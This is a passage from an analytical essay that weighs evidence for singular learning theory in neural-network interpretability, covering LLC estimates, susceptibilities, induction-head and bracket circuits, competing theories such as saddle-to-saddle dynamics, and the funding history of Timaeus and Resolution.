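- They compared what one first-layer head did at two points in training. At step 8,500, ablating it damaged predictions within words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient". By the end, those words were no longer among the most affected. The head now mattered for closing brackets and quotation marks, as did a particular head in the second layer.
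- They used path patching, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves the other connections alone. When they replaced the first-layer multigram heads' contributions to the second-layer bracket head with averages, its predictions for nested brackets got worse, starting at about the expected time. For brackets that weren't nested, the effect was small by the end of training.
- They calculated composition scores, Anthropic's measure of how strongly one head reads from another. The scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads rose together during the fourth stage.

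This is good evidence that the heads cooperate, and it doesn't depend on trusting the LLC estimates. The researchers used the refined LLC to decide where to look, then confirmed what they found with established methods from mechanistic interpretability. For the bracket test, they could take the ground truth from the text itself, because an opening bracket determines which closing bracket is correct.

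The researchers believed this was the first circuit for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language. Their account is less complete than Anthropic's account of the induction circuit. They showed which heads are involved and roughly when those heads began to work together, but did not identify the algorithm. The path-patching test also covers only one of the six multigram heads in the second layer.

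### From LLCs to susceptibilities

A refined LLC needs new samples for every dataset. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to use samples that rely only on the original data to predict how a head would respond to many small changes in that data.

Let φ be the rise in loss when only one head's parameters vary. Its average over the sampled settings is the head's refined LLC divided by nβ. Now mix a small fraction h of some other data q′ into the training distribution q:

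q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ changes as h increases from zero, divided by nβ. A short calculation turns this into a covariance:

χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

Here L is the loss on the original data and L′ is the loss on the new data. Researchers sample many slightly altered versions of the network and check whether the alterations that do the most harm overall also do the most harm on the new data relative to the old.

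The idea comes from physics, where random fluctuations in a material reveal how it would respond to an outside force. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated magnet, a 20-by-20 grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to point the same way as their neighbours. A wall with one small gap divides the grid in half. At moderate temperatures, a single spin's fluctuations covary up to about 25 times as strongly with the total spin on its own side as with the total on the other side, so one could detect the wall without seeing the grid.

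The example also shows how the method can fail. Near the temperature at which the whole magnet becomes ordered, the ratio falls towards 1 and the wall almost disappears from the measurements. Sampling a neural network also requires choosing a temperature and other settings, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of these settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood.

The added data can be as small as one token y after one context x. In that case

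χ_xy = −Cov(φ, ℓ_xy − L)

where ℓ_xy is the loss on that token. Once the average for each head has been subtracted, a negative value means that changes to the head that hurt the network overall also tend to make this token less likely. Baker and colleagues call this "expression", since the head seems to favour the token. A positive value indicates "suppression".

### What the principal components show

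Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and arranged them in a response matrix for each layer, with a row for every token and a column for every head. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combination of columns that accounts for the most variation, then the combination that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

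| Component | Variance in first layer | Variance in second layer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | All heads respond together |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit against the other heads |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly related to closing brackets |

The first component dominates because the heads in a layer respond to most tokens in nearly the same way. With eight heads on equal scales, these percentages imply an average correlation between heads of about 0.95 in the first layer and 0.99 in the second. Tokens that start a word tend to fall at one end of this component, and tokens that finish a word at the other. Baker and colleagues interpret the component as a sign that the model has learned where words begin and end.

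The second component separates the induction circuit from the other heads. Its tiny share of the variance doesn't mean it is noise. In the first layer it explains 39% of the variance that the first component leaves unexplained, and in the second layer 45%, and it picked out the induction circuit in all four training runs.

The small percentage matters for anyone who hopes to find unknown circuits this way. PCA users commonly keep only enough components to explain, say, 95% of the variance, which would discard the induction circuit. A component's size also doesn't show whether it corresponds to a circuit. Baker and colleagues could interpret the second component because they already knew which heads to look for.

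The heads had to split into two groups, because the first component has the same sign for every head and the second must be perpendicular to it, which requires both positive and negative signs. It is more impressive that these particular heads ended up together. In the main model, one group had three heads from the first layer and two from the second. If we chose three first-layer heads and two second-layer heads at random, the chance of getting exactly these five would be 1 in 1,568.

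But the five heads do not exactly match the known circuit. Four of the five are the previous-token and induction heads we would expect from Anthropic's description, but the fifth, the current-token head, is not in that description. Later work by the same group defines the induction circuit to include it, although the refined-LLC researchers had said they did not fully understand what it does. Susceptibilities may have revealed another member of the circuit, or the definition may have expanded to fit the result. Ablating that head's connections to the induction heads could help decide between these explanations.

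The token-level results are harder to check. In the examples Baker and colleagues plotted, susceptibilities had almost no correlation with the change in loss when a head was removed. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. It also means that ablation, the usual check, can't easily confirm their claim that most heads outside the induction circuit suppress induction patterns. Olsson and colleagues had already reported "anti-induction" heads, so the general idea of suppression was not new.

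### The spacing fin

The clearest case of an unexpected structure came from a plot in *Embryology of a Language Model*. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) put the heads from both layers in one matrix, so that each token had 16 susceptibilities. They then plotted 260,000 tokens with UMAP, a method that flattens high-dimensional data while trying to keep close neighbours together. The tokens formed a long, thin shape, which the researchers called the "rainbow serpent".

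Part of this was a rediscovery. The serpent thickened between steps 9,000 and 17,500 as induction patterns separated from other tokens, and according to earlier measurements, the induction circuit formed during the same period. In the combined matrix, the second principal component explained 2.62% of the variance and separated the circuit less neatly than it had when each layer was analyzed separately.

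The new part was a fin of spacing tokens, such as spaces, newlines and tabs. Most were spaces that followed other spaces. Tokens further out in the fin followed longer runs of spaces, and some at the edge followed hundreds.

UMAP can produce shapes that aren't in the data, so Wang and colleagues redrew the picture with a wide range of settings and ignored anything that did not appear every time. They also averaged the original susceptibilities, without UMAP, for each number of preceding spaces, and the averages shifted as that number increased. All four training runs produced a fin. In the main run it broke away from the body and rejoined it, but in two of the others it didn't.

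The best evidence that the fin is real comes from changing the training data. Wang and Murfet replaced runs of spaces with single spaces and trained a new model. When they tested it on the original text, the tokens that had formed the fin were spread out near the tail. They then tried to create a fin by replacing about half of the closing curly brackets in the original data with runs of up to 50. The model trained on this data had a new fin, ordered by the number of preceding brackets.

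These experiments show that the fin reflects something the network learns from long runs in its data. They don't establish Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the network counts spaces, because a network that became more confident of another space as the run continued might put the tokens in a similar order. Wang and colleagues propose no mechanism, and the structure may be spread across many heads. It is also too faint to see in a plot of the first three principal components, even though these explain 98.4% of the variance.

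Nobody had defined a ground truth for the fin in advance. The only measure to check it against is the number of preceding spaces, which anyone can count in the text, and the researchers chose it after noticing the shape. The fin is therefore a better example of discovery than the induction results, but there is less to test it against. It may be partly a product of the model's small vocabulary, which leaves many spaces as separate tokens. A model with a different tokenizer might not develop such a structure.

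### Clusters in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) replaced visual inspection with an automatic search and moved to a more ordinary language model, Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, taken from 13 kinds of text.

They first subtracted each token's average across heads, which removed the shared response that had dominated the earlier analyses and left only the differences between heads. They then linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for sets with many links inside and few leading out. They measured separation by conductance, roughly the share of a set's links that leave it, so a low value indicates a well-separated cluster.

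The search found 510 clusters. Some contain one token in one role. For example, the asterisk falls into different clusters when it means multiplication and when it marks italics. Others contain different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Claude Opus 4.5 labeled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. The researchers also examined 30 random clusters closely, and in most of these, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

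For an outside comparison, Gordon and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Anthropic was one of several groups that developed the method for language models. Lan and colleagues had extracted the features from the larger Pythia-70M. Gordon and colleagues counted a match when a feature was unusually active on a cluster's tokens and had low activity on tokens from a random selection of other clusters. They found a match for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%).

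Gordon and colleagues take this as validation that the two methods recover similar structure. The comparison does suggest that many of the clusters aren't just accidents of the clustering procedure, but it is a fairly weak test of whether they reveal how the network makes its predictions. Many clusters consist of a single token, and a feature that responds to that token could match the cluster without sharing its finer meaning. The timing also differs, because susceptibilities concern how the network predicts a token, whereas the features used in the comparison are active once the network has read it.

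Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the percentage. Several features can be active on one token, but their procedure puts each token in at most one cluster, so a token with two overlapping patterns can match on only one of them. The features also come from a different model.

The matched clusters are mostly evidence of agreement with an existing method. Any discoveries are more likely to be among the 251 without a match, but a cluster may lack a match because the dictionary has a gap, the two models differ, or the cluster is poor. Gordon and colleagues also describe linked clusters for the successive parts of an HTML tag and note that Anthropic had found a very similar network of features in 2023.

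### Larger models

Gordon and colleagues tested whether the clusters from Pythia-14M held together in larger Pythia models, from 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They kept the same sets of tokens and recalculated the links from each larger model's susceptibilities. The clusters' conductance stayed well below 1 in every model, while random sets of tokens scored about 1. This suggests that the larger models respond to many of the same patterns. However, random sets are a weak baseline because many clusters share a token.

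Gordon and colleagues found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, when they searched the larger models directly. A larger model has presumably learned more patterns, so the method seems to lose resolution as models grow. The researchers suggest that sampling becomes harder and distances noisier in higher dimensions.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. Baker and colleagues report spending about $2,000 to measure every attention head at one checkpoint of a 410-million-parameter model, and about $5,000 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They don't expect PCA alone to reveal interesting structure at that size, and they leave open whether more complex analysis will.

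### Running the method in reverse

Susceptibilities predict how a network's structure will respond to a change in the data. Wang and Murfet turned this around to ask which change in the data would produce a desired structure, a problem they call patterning. If dh is a small change in the weights on the training examples and dμ is the resulting change in the measured structure, then

dμ = χ dh

where χ is now the whole matrix of susceptibilities. The smallest change in the data that comes closest to a chosen target is

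dh = χ† dμ_target

Here χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix doesn't have one. If the target is a single principal component, the formula reduces to reweighting each token according to its score on that component.

Wang and Murfet applied this rule to the second component in the 3-million-parameter model, where tokens in induction patterns have strongly negative scores. They multiplied the loss on tokens with the most negative scores by 0, 1, 2 or 4, left the loss on tokens with positive scores unchanged, and used intermediate weights for the rest. They trained four models with each setting for about 20,000 steps.

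| Weight on the most negative tokens | Induction heads | Variance explained by component 2 (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost entirely prevented | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Earlier and stronger | 2.88% |
| 4 | Earlier and stronger, often three | 2.16% |

Wang and Murfet plot the speed-up but don't give it as a number of steps. They judged the heads by their prefix-matching and previous-token scores, so the ground truth again came from Anthropic.

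The result is clear but not very surprising, because a network is unlikely to learn to complete repeated sequences if training doesn't reward it for doing so. A simple search for repeated pairs of tokens could also find most of those sequences, and Wang and Murfet did not compare their method with one. The comparison would be worth making, because calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

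### Choosing between two algorithms

The other experiment is a stronger test. It uses a task from Li and colleagues (2025), in which a small transformer has to decide whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. Imagine a running count that goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket. A network could use either of two rules:

- Equal-Count accepts any sequence whose count ends at zero.
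- Nested also requires that the count never falls below zero.

The training data leave out every sequence on which the rules disagree, such as "))((", so both rules fit the data perfectly. Li and colleagues tested networks on the omitted sequences. A network that follows Nested rejects them and scores near 1, while one that follows Equal-Count accepts them and scores near 0.

When both rules have the same loss, SLT predicts a preference for the one with the lower LLC, so Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other. They measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 sequences in 30 trained networks and compared the networks closest to each rule. Two recognisable types of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. In "almost equal" sequences, the numbers of opening and closing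 brackets differ by two, and the running count tends to stay below zero.

Wang and Murfet made a new dataset with many more examples of each type, then trained 100 networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Intended effect on LLCs | Measured effect on LLCs | Mean test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Raise Nested | Raised Nested, barely changed Equal-Count | 0.004 |
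| More "almost equal" | Raise Equal-Count | Lowered both, Nested much more | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" examples, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, and the LLCs changed as intended. With more "almost equal" examples, the networks shifted towards Nested, as Wang and Murfet wanted, but the LLC of Equal-Count fell when it should have risen. The difference between the two LLCs still changed in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a theory of very small changes. This is plausible because they had removed about two thirds of the original incorrect sequences to make room.

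This comes close to the experiment that the induction-head studies lacked, because it changes the degeneracy of two solutions while both stay perfectly accurate. But along with the LLCs, the new examples change the gradients that SGD follows from the first step. For example, if many incorrect sequences spend most of their length below zero, learning to detect a negative count reduces the loss more early in training. This could push networks towards Nested regardless of any change in the LLCs.

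The ground truth here came from Li and colleagues, who had defined both the rules and the test, and not from Anthropic. But the experiment did not uncover an unknown algorithm, because Wang and Murfet already knew both rules and chose their data using networks that followed each one. To steer a network away from an unidentified algorithm, they would first need a way to find it.

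## Do these results support the theory or only its measuring tool?

The results support the measuring tool better than the theory. Estimated LLCs tend to change when a network's structure changes. There is much less evidence that degeneracy determines how networks develop, and the two cases barely test whether SLT explains generalisation. Other theories explain some of the same phenomena without the LLC, and several make more specific predictions.

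### Three claims and what would count against them

| Claim | Toy result that would count against it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the estimated LLC changes when structure changes | The estimate stays flat through a known transition, or moves just as much when no such structure forms | It rose at the known transitions, but in the 2026 replication it drifted most in a control without superposition |
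| Development: degeneracy determines which structures form, and when | The posterior switches at the wrong number of samples, or SGD moves to a solution with both lower loss and lower LLC | The posterior switched near the published prediction, and no SGD transition lowered both |
| Generalisation: SLT explains why networks do well on new data | Among solutions that fit the training data equally well, those with low LLCs do worse on new data | Neither test case made this comparison |

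A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. By this standard, most tests of the detection claim have been easy. When a toy network goes from a square to a pentagon, several weights change together, so almost any quantity calculated from the weights will change too. The total length of the arrows would probably detect the transition as well as the LLC does. Detecting a transition that was already known therefore shows only that the estimator isn't badly broken.

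A harder test would include training runs in which nothing new forms and would compare the LLC with measures that take less computation. Researchers would also have to mark the transitions on the LLC curve before looking inside the network. Further examples of known transitions add less. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), for instance, reports that LLC estimates rise rapidly as regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) drops. This result extends the pattern to a new kind of training, but the test is still an easy one.

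Networks with a known LLC provide a better check on the estimator. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking*, trained linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a narrower middle layer of r units. The true LLC is 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates was about 87.3r − 0.43r², which has the right shape, but its coefficients are about 13% to 14% too small.

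The predicted switch from pentagon to hexagon was a fair test of SLT, even though the polygons were already known. Nobody knew beforehand how many samples the switch would take, and a formula that ignored degeneracy would have given a very different number, so a wrong theory could easily have failed. However, the unexplained factor of two makes the test less severe because it leaves two candidate predictions.

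That test was about a Bayesian learner. For SGD, the nearest equivalent is the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which the toy model was unlikely to contradict. The falling LLCs in the linear-regression transformer may challenge it. Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment was a more demanding test because it deliberately changed the LLCs, though it changed other things too.

### Does a low LLC mean a simple function?

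AI safety researcher Joar Skalse makes the best-known objection to the generalisation claim in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (November 2023). A network with more parameters than data points can usually fit its data with many functions that would fail on new inputs, yet training tends to find one that works on them. SLT shows that a Bayesian learner comes to favour solutions with low LLCs. This explains generalisation only if those solutions also suit real problems, which depends on how the particular model turns parameters into functions.

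Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

The functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit the single data point x = 1, y = 1 perfectly. Most people would guess the constant. Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lowest LLC, because more of its parameters can change without changing the function, so learning would favor the more complicated answer.

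The example does not work as stated. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient contributes 1/2 to the LLC whether its value is 0 or 1, so both functions have an LLC of 5/2. They differ only in the multiplicity m. At their most degenerate settings, m is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the constant. If the loss depends only on the single data point, the LLC is 1/2 for both.

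The general point still holds, because Lau and colleagues' blended model, in which a random lookup table has a lower LLC than the identity function, supports it equally well. Murfet, replying under the post, was unsure which polynomial had the lower LLC but accepted that such examples exist. He answered that the LLC measures complexity relative to a model, in the sense of how hard it is to refine an almost correct parameter setting in that model. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, involves no such refinement. A model can therefore make refinement easy near a function that needs a long program.

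Murfet then separated two questions. One is how models with more parameters than data can generalise at all, which he thought SLT came close to answering, subject to doubts about infinite data and SGD. The other is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Here SLT offers a formula for the expected error on new data after n samples:

G(n) = L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

L₀ is roughly the solution's loss, and ν is the singular fluctuation, another quantity from SLT. With this formula, the question becomes why neural networks have low values of L₀, λ and ν on natural data. Murfet considered this real progress but said that SLT had no answer to the new question. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. Both agreed that SLT was more promising as a theory of phase transitions, so the evidence from the two test cases matters more to its standing.

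Skalse's own explanation is that far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, and that SGD behaves roughly like a random draw from all the settings that fit the training data. One commenter objected that this is close to what the LLC measures. Both ideas concern volume in parameter space, but the LLC measures how quickly a volume shrinks as the allowed loss falls, not how large it is.

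The test cases do not help decide between these views. In the toy model, the hexagon does better than the pentagon on both training data and new data, so they are not an example of solutions that fit the training data equally well but generalise differently. The induction-head experiments did not compare such solutions either.

The toy model does bear on one of Skalse's technical points. SLT's main theorems assume that the loss is analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Networks with ReLUs can violate this. Skalse was not very worried about the assumption by itself, but argued that SLT's conclusions could fail when it is combined with the limit of infinite data. Chen and colleagues found that the toy model's loss is not analytic at the squares, so the theorems don't guarantee the free energy formula there. The formula still predicted the switch from square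 to pentagon in the five-feature model, which is mildly reassuring.

### From Bayesian learning to SGD

Vanessa Kosoy's objection is to the development claim. Reviewing the programme that Hoogland and colleagues had announced, Kosoy thought SLT still lacked an account of what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, which is also Skalse's complaint, and a link between Bayesian inference and SGD. Exact Bayesian inference requires far too much computation, so SGD must be doing something else.

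Kosoy suggested replacing the ideal Bayesian learner with a practical algorithm, such as a sampler that approaches the posterior through many random steps. A geometric quantity might then control how long the sampler takes to settle, just as the LLC controls how many samples a Bayesian learner needs. The toy model shows why this would be useful, since the SGD runs stopped before reaching the hexagons, which had higher posterior probability. The free energy determines which arrangement is more probable, but not how hard it is to reach. The SGD runs also count against Skalse's view that SGD is close enough to Bayesian sampling that the difference doesn't matter much.

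Lakkapragada tried to infer the timing of grokking from free energy in networks that learn addition modulo 53. Of 500 networks, 168 grokked. The fitted slope had the sign that Lakkapragada's hypothesis required, but the fit was poor. Whether a larger fall in free energy went with a shorter or longer delay depends on the sign convention. Lakkapragada lists measuring free-energy barriers between regions as an open problem, which is closely related to Kosoy's.

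*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives one of two later replies to Kosoy. It points out that Khan and Rue derived SGD and many other training methods as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. This relates SGD more closely to Bayesian learning, but it doesn't establish that one SGD run visits regions of parameter space in proportion to their posterior weight.

The other reply is to claim less for the theory. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each training checkpoint as a "local Bayesian model". Researchers can study the posterior there without assuming anything about why SGD arrived at that point. This approach is a reasonable basis for the detection claim, but it doesn't answer Kosoy's objection to the development claim.

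### Many parameters and limited data

Dmitry Vaintrob, who had earlier used the LLC estimator to study modular addition, argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (2025) that SLT's formula might be inaccurate for real networks even if SGD were perfectly Bayesian. Vaintrob accepts that the formula is exact for a fixed network as the number of samples goes to infinity. But real networks have so many parameters that, in the worst case, the formula might need exponentially many samples to become accurate.

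The formula also depends on exact singularities, and a tiny disturbance can remove one. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w². Its true LLC is 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. But the terms are equal at w = 0.01, where the loss is only 0.00000002, and a learner needs around 50 million samples to detect differences that small. With far fewer samples, it behaves as though the LLC were 1/4. The exact LLC would then predict the learner's behavior poorly, and an estimate made at a realistic number of samples might predict it better.

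Vaintrob gives two examples in which SLT's approximation fails at realistic sizes:

- In networks that learn modular addition with a squared-error loss, a mean-field theory treats the weights of each neuron as a random draw from one shared distribution. It predicts the free energy accurately. The leading coefficient comes from a numerical integral and need not be a rational number, whereas a true LLC always is.
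- When one approximates a weight matrix by a product of two narrower matrices, the exact Bayesian answer depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions. In trained networks, most of these values decline gradually, roughly as i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5) for the i-th largest. SLT's prediction needs a clear gap between large values and zeros. Without the gap, it gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong.

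Lakkapragada's polynomial experiment is a simpler illustration. A polynomial model of degree d is regular, so its LLC should be about d/2, but the estimates were lower, especially when the inputs came from a narrower interval. Lakkapragada suggests that different coefficients can give the same function on a short interval, but two polynomials that agree on a whole interval have identical coefficients. More likely, high powers of x are tiny over most of the interval, so their coefficients hardly affect the loss and the sampler can vary them almost freely. At the highest degrees, up to about 1,000, the 500 data points were also too few to determine the coefficients.

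Vaintrob concedes that worst-case bounds are often too pessimistic, and hopes SLT might still work in some smaller set of variables than the weights. A commenter on Skalse's post earlier guessed that realistic networks have enough data for approximate singularities to show up in measurements. That guess may be true of some networks, but someone has to demonstrate it for each kind.

Vaintrob is enthusiastic about much of the empirical work on susceptibilities and attention heads, but thinks it validates a broader thermodynamic way of studying networks, of which SLT is one special case. Free energy, susceptibility and heat capacity (which corresponds to the LLC estimate) are general quantities from statistical physics, and researchers can measure them whether or not a singularity controls the result.

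The toy model results answer part of the objection. The free energy formula worked at a few hundred samples, far from the infinite-sample limit, but only in a tiny model whose data followed the idealised distribution exactly. Hoogland and colleagues made no numerical prediction from the formula for the much larger transformer with induction heads, so neither experiment tested such a prediction in a large network, where Vaintrob expects it to fail.

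### Stepwise learning without the LLC

Researchers had a theory of plateaus and sudden drops in the loss before anyone applied SLT to them. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Training slows near a saddle, which produces a plateau, and then speeds up as it escapes. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training repeats this at one saddle after another.

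The clearest case is a deep linear network that starts with very small weights. Suppose the data contain two patterns, with strengths 1 and 0.5, and the weights for both start at 0.001. Early in training, each set of weights grows exponentially at a rate equal to its pattern's strength. The weights for the stronger pattern reach size 1 after about 6.9 units of time, when those for the weaker one are only about 0.03. The network has then learned one pattern and is near a saddle. The weaker pattern's weights reach size 1 at about 13.8, and their growth causes the next drop in the loss.

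*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) conjectures that deep linear networks visit saddles of increasing rank, which is roughly the number of patterns learned. Its theorem covers only the move between the first two saddles. Other researchers have since proved similar results for some linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

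Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extended the idea to convolutional and attention-based networks. They showed that a solution of a small network reappears inside a larger one as a point with zero gradient, often a saddle. The larger network can then move along paths on which it behaves like a network with one more working unit, such as a neuron or an attention head. From an analysis of two-layer networks, they predicted how the plateaus would respond to changes in the experiment:

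| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Add more units | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Make all patterns equally strong | Only the initial plateau remains | Shorter plateaus, but they remain |

Their simulations agreed. They also predicted that larger random starting weights would shorten the plateaus, and that a linear network with large weights of low rank would skip the initial plateau but still have later ones. They had not seen this last behaviour reported before. The theory also predicts no stages in some cases, such as networks that start with large random weights.

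SLT makes no comparable predictions about plateau length, because its free energy depends on the data, the loss, the prior and the LLC, and a Bayesian posterior has no starting weights or learning speed. But both theories predict that a network tends to move from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, so the opposing staircases in the toy model are not evidence for one over the other. Chen and colleagues recognised the similarity and suggested that SLT might supply a general measure of complexity, whereas the earlier work had used a different measure for each problem.

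That would be an advantage, since Zhang and colleagues' theory does not directly cover the toy model. They count working hidden units, while the toy model usually keeps both of its hidden dimensions in use and changes how many features it represents. Their theory also does not predict the number of samples at which a posterior would switch, so of the two theories, only SLT makes the pentagon-to-hexagon prediction.

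The task in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) might allow a more direct comparison. The next token depended on three groups of earlier positions, some more important than others. At first, all the attention heads learned the most important group. Later, heads split off one by one to learn the rest. When the groups were equally important, the network learned in two stages instead of three. When the starting weights were exactly symmetric, it learned only one pattern.

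Yüksel and colleagues explain these stages with saddle-to-saddle dynamics, with proofs for a simplified version of the task. They also found that networks trained on less data completed fewer stages. We would expect something similar from SLT, because a Bayesian learner with few samples gives more weight to simpler solutions. One could calculate the loss and LLC of each partial solution and see whether the free energy formula gives the right thresholds.

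### Induction heads without the LLC

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the cause of the sudden drop in loss by intervening during training. They gave two-layer attention-only transformers two labeled images of handwritten characters, then a third to label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network had to find the answer in the sequence itself. It first reached 50% accuracy by guessing between the two labels it had seen. Then the loss fell abruptly as induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to almost 100%.

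To find out why, Singh and colleagues held chosen internal signals at fixed values throughout training, a method they call clamping. They identified three smaller circuits that each developed smoothly, and concluded that their interaction could produce the abrupt drop. Copying the correct label to the output was part of the difficulty, although earlier researchers had often assumed it was easy. The properties of the data affected how quickly each circuit formed, which changed when the drop occurred.

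Singh and colleagues also trained networks with only one working head in the second layer. Each could solve the task, but the drop in loss came later than with all eight. This fits Zhang and colleagues' later prediction that more heads shorten the plateau, although that prediction came from an analysis of linear attention, and Singh and colleagues used ordinary attention. The clamping experiments explain more than they predict. Still, they give causal evidence about how induction heads form, whereas the language model's LLC curve only coincides in time with their formation.

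Muşat and colleagues make a more exact prediction, which their experiments matched. Besides confining training to 19 dimensions, they worked out how the three important parameters grow when a sequence contains N pairs of items and labels. The parameter that sends the retrieved label to the output emerges first, after a time proportional to N. The one that matches the query to the right item comes next, and the one that makes each label attend to the preceding item comes last, both after a time proportional to N². When N is large, doubling the number of pairs should therefore make an induction head take about four times as long to form.

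The proof of the timing relies on strong assumptions, including zero starting weights, perpendicular inputs and a network in which only those three parameters can change. The order also looks different in the language model, where previous-token heads formed before the induction heads' attention patterns. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the future induction heads had begun to read from first-layer heads much earlier, and previous-token heads have other uses in natural text. SLT has not produced a comparable law for how context length affects the time to form an induction head, and it is hard to see how it could without a theory of SGD.

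*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) presents the theory closest in approach to SLT. The theory is Bayesian and predicts transitions as the amount of data grows, but it does not use the LLC. Lavie and colleagues studied the first half of an induction circuit, in which a head copies the previous token. They derived a posterior over the head's whole attention pattern and reduced it to two numbers, one for attending equally to every position and one for copying.

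With softmax, the function that ordinary transformers use to turn attention scores into weights, the theory predicts a sudden switch from equal attention to copying. In the main example, this happens at about 300 training sequences, a number that grows roughly as L(log L)², where L is the sequence length. Linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, should instead start to attend equally in a continuous transition and then move gradually towards copying. Both predictions held when the posterior was sampled with SGLD and when networks were trained with Adam, a common variant of SGD. Every Adam run with softmax reached the best minimum, but the Adam results for linear attention include only the runs that did.

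This is a severe test, because the theory predicted where the change would happen and whether it would be abrupt. It also connects a Bayesian calculation to ordinary training more directly than the induction-head experiments with the LLC did. However, the transition is between networks trained on different amounts of data, so it doesn't show when the change happens within a single run. Muşat and colleagues' theory addresses that timing, but as Lavie and colleagues point out, timescales alone cannot distinguish a true phase transition from a gradual crossover.

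The success of this theory partly supports SLT. The posterior depends on how many weight settings produce the same attention pattern, so degeneracy in a broad sense still matters. But Lavie and colleagues let the width of the network go to infinity, whereas SLT keeps the network fixed and lets the number of samples go to infinity. Their results support the Bayesian approach but don't show that the LLC is the right summary of degeneracy.

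Researchers could attempt the same prediction with SLT. Exact LLCs are available for some other networks, such as shallow quadratic networks, for which *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives them. If someone calculated the loss and LLC of equal attention and of copying in Lavie and colleagues' model, they could use the free energy formula to predict the critical number of sequences and compare it with the observed 300.

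## Did the borrowed problems win the theory a hearing?

SLT got a hearing from AI safety funders, then from conference and journal reviewers and a government institute. Timaeus started with four people and $145,000 in October 2023, and by 2026 it was part of an organisation with a $160 million grant. The toy model and induction heads helped it build a research record, but much of the money came for other reasons. Timaeus's main progress reports contain no sign that Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI has used the LLC.

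### Money and staff

The first research money came through Manifund, which gives experts, called regrantors, budgets to distribute as they choose. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* includes a timeline of the main grants, and other records add some details.

| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 |
| Autumn 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $455,000 |
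| 2024 | Manifund regrantors and donors | $80,680 |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy (two grants) | $1,557,000 |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | About $2 million |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $160 million |

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. The list leaves out some smaller funders and grants from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported a staff of eight and about $2.5 million in funding for 2025.

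Growth was less steady than the table suggests. The $80,680 in 2024 came in response to a request for $670,000. In January 2026, Timaeus was hiring researchers on hourly contracts tied to grants of six months to a year, and could not promise longer posts until it had confirmed more funding.

In June 2026, Timaeus merged with researchers from AISI's alignment team to form a nonprofit called Sequent, soon renamed Resolution. Four of the seven named founders came from Timaeus, including Murfet and Hoogland. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. $52 million of its $160 million grant depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

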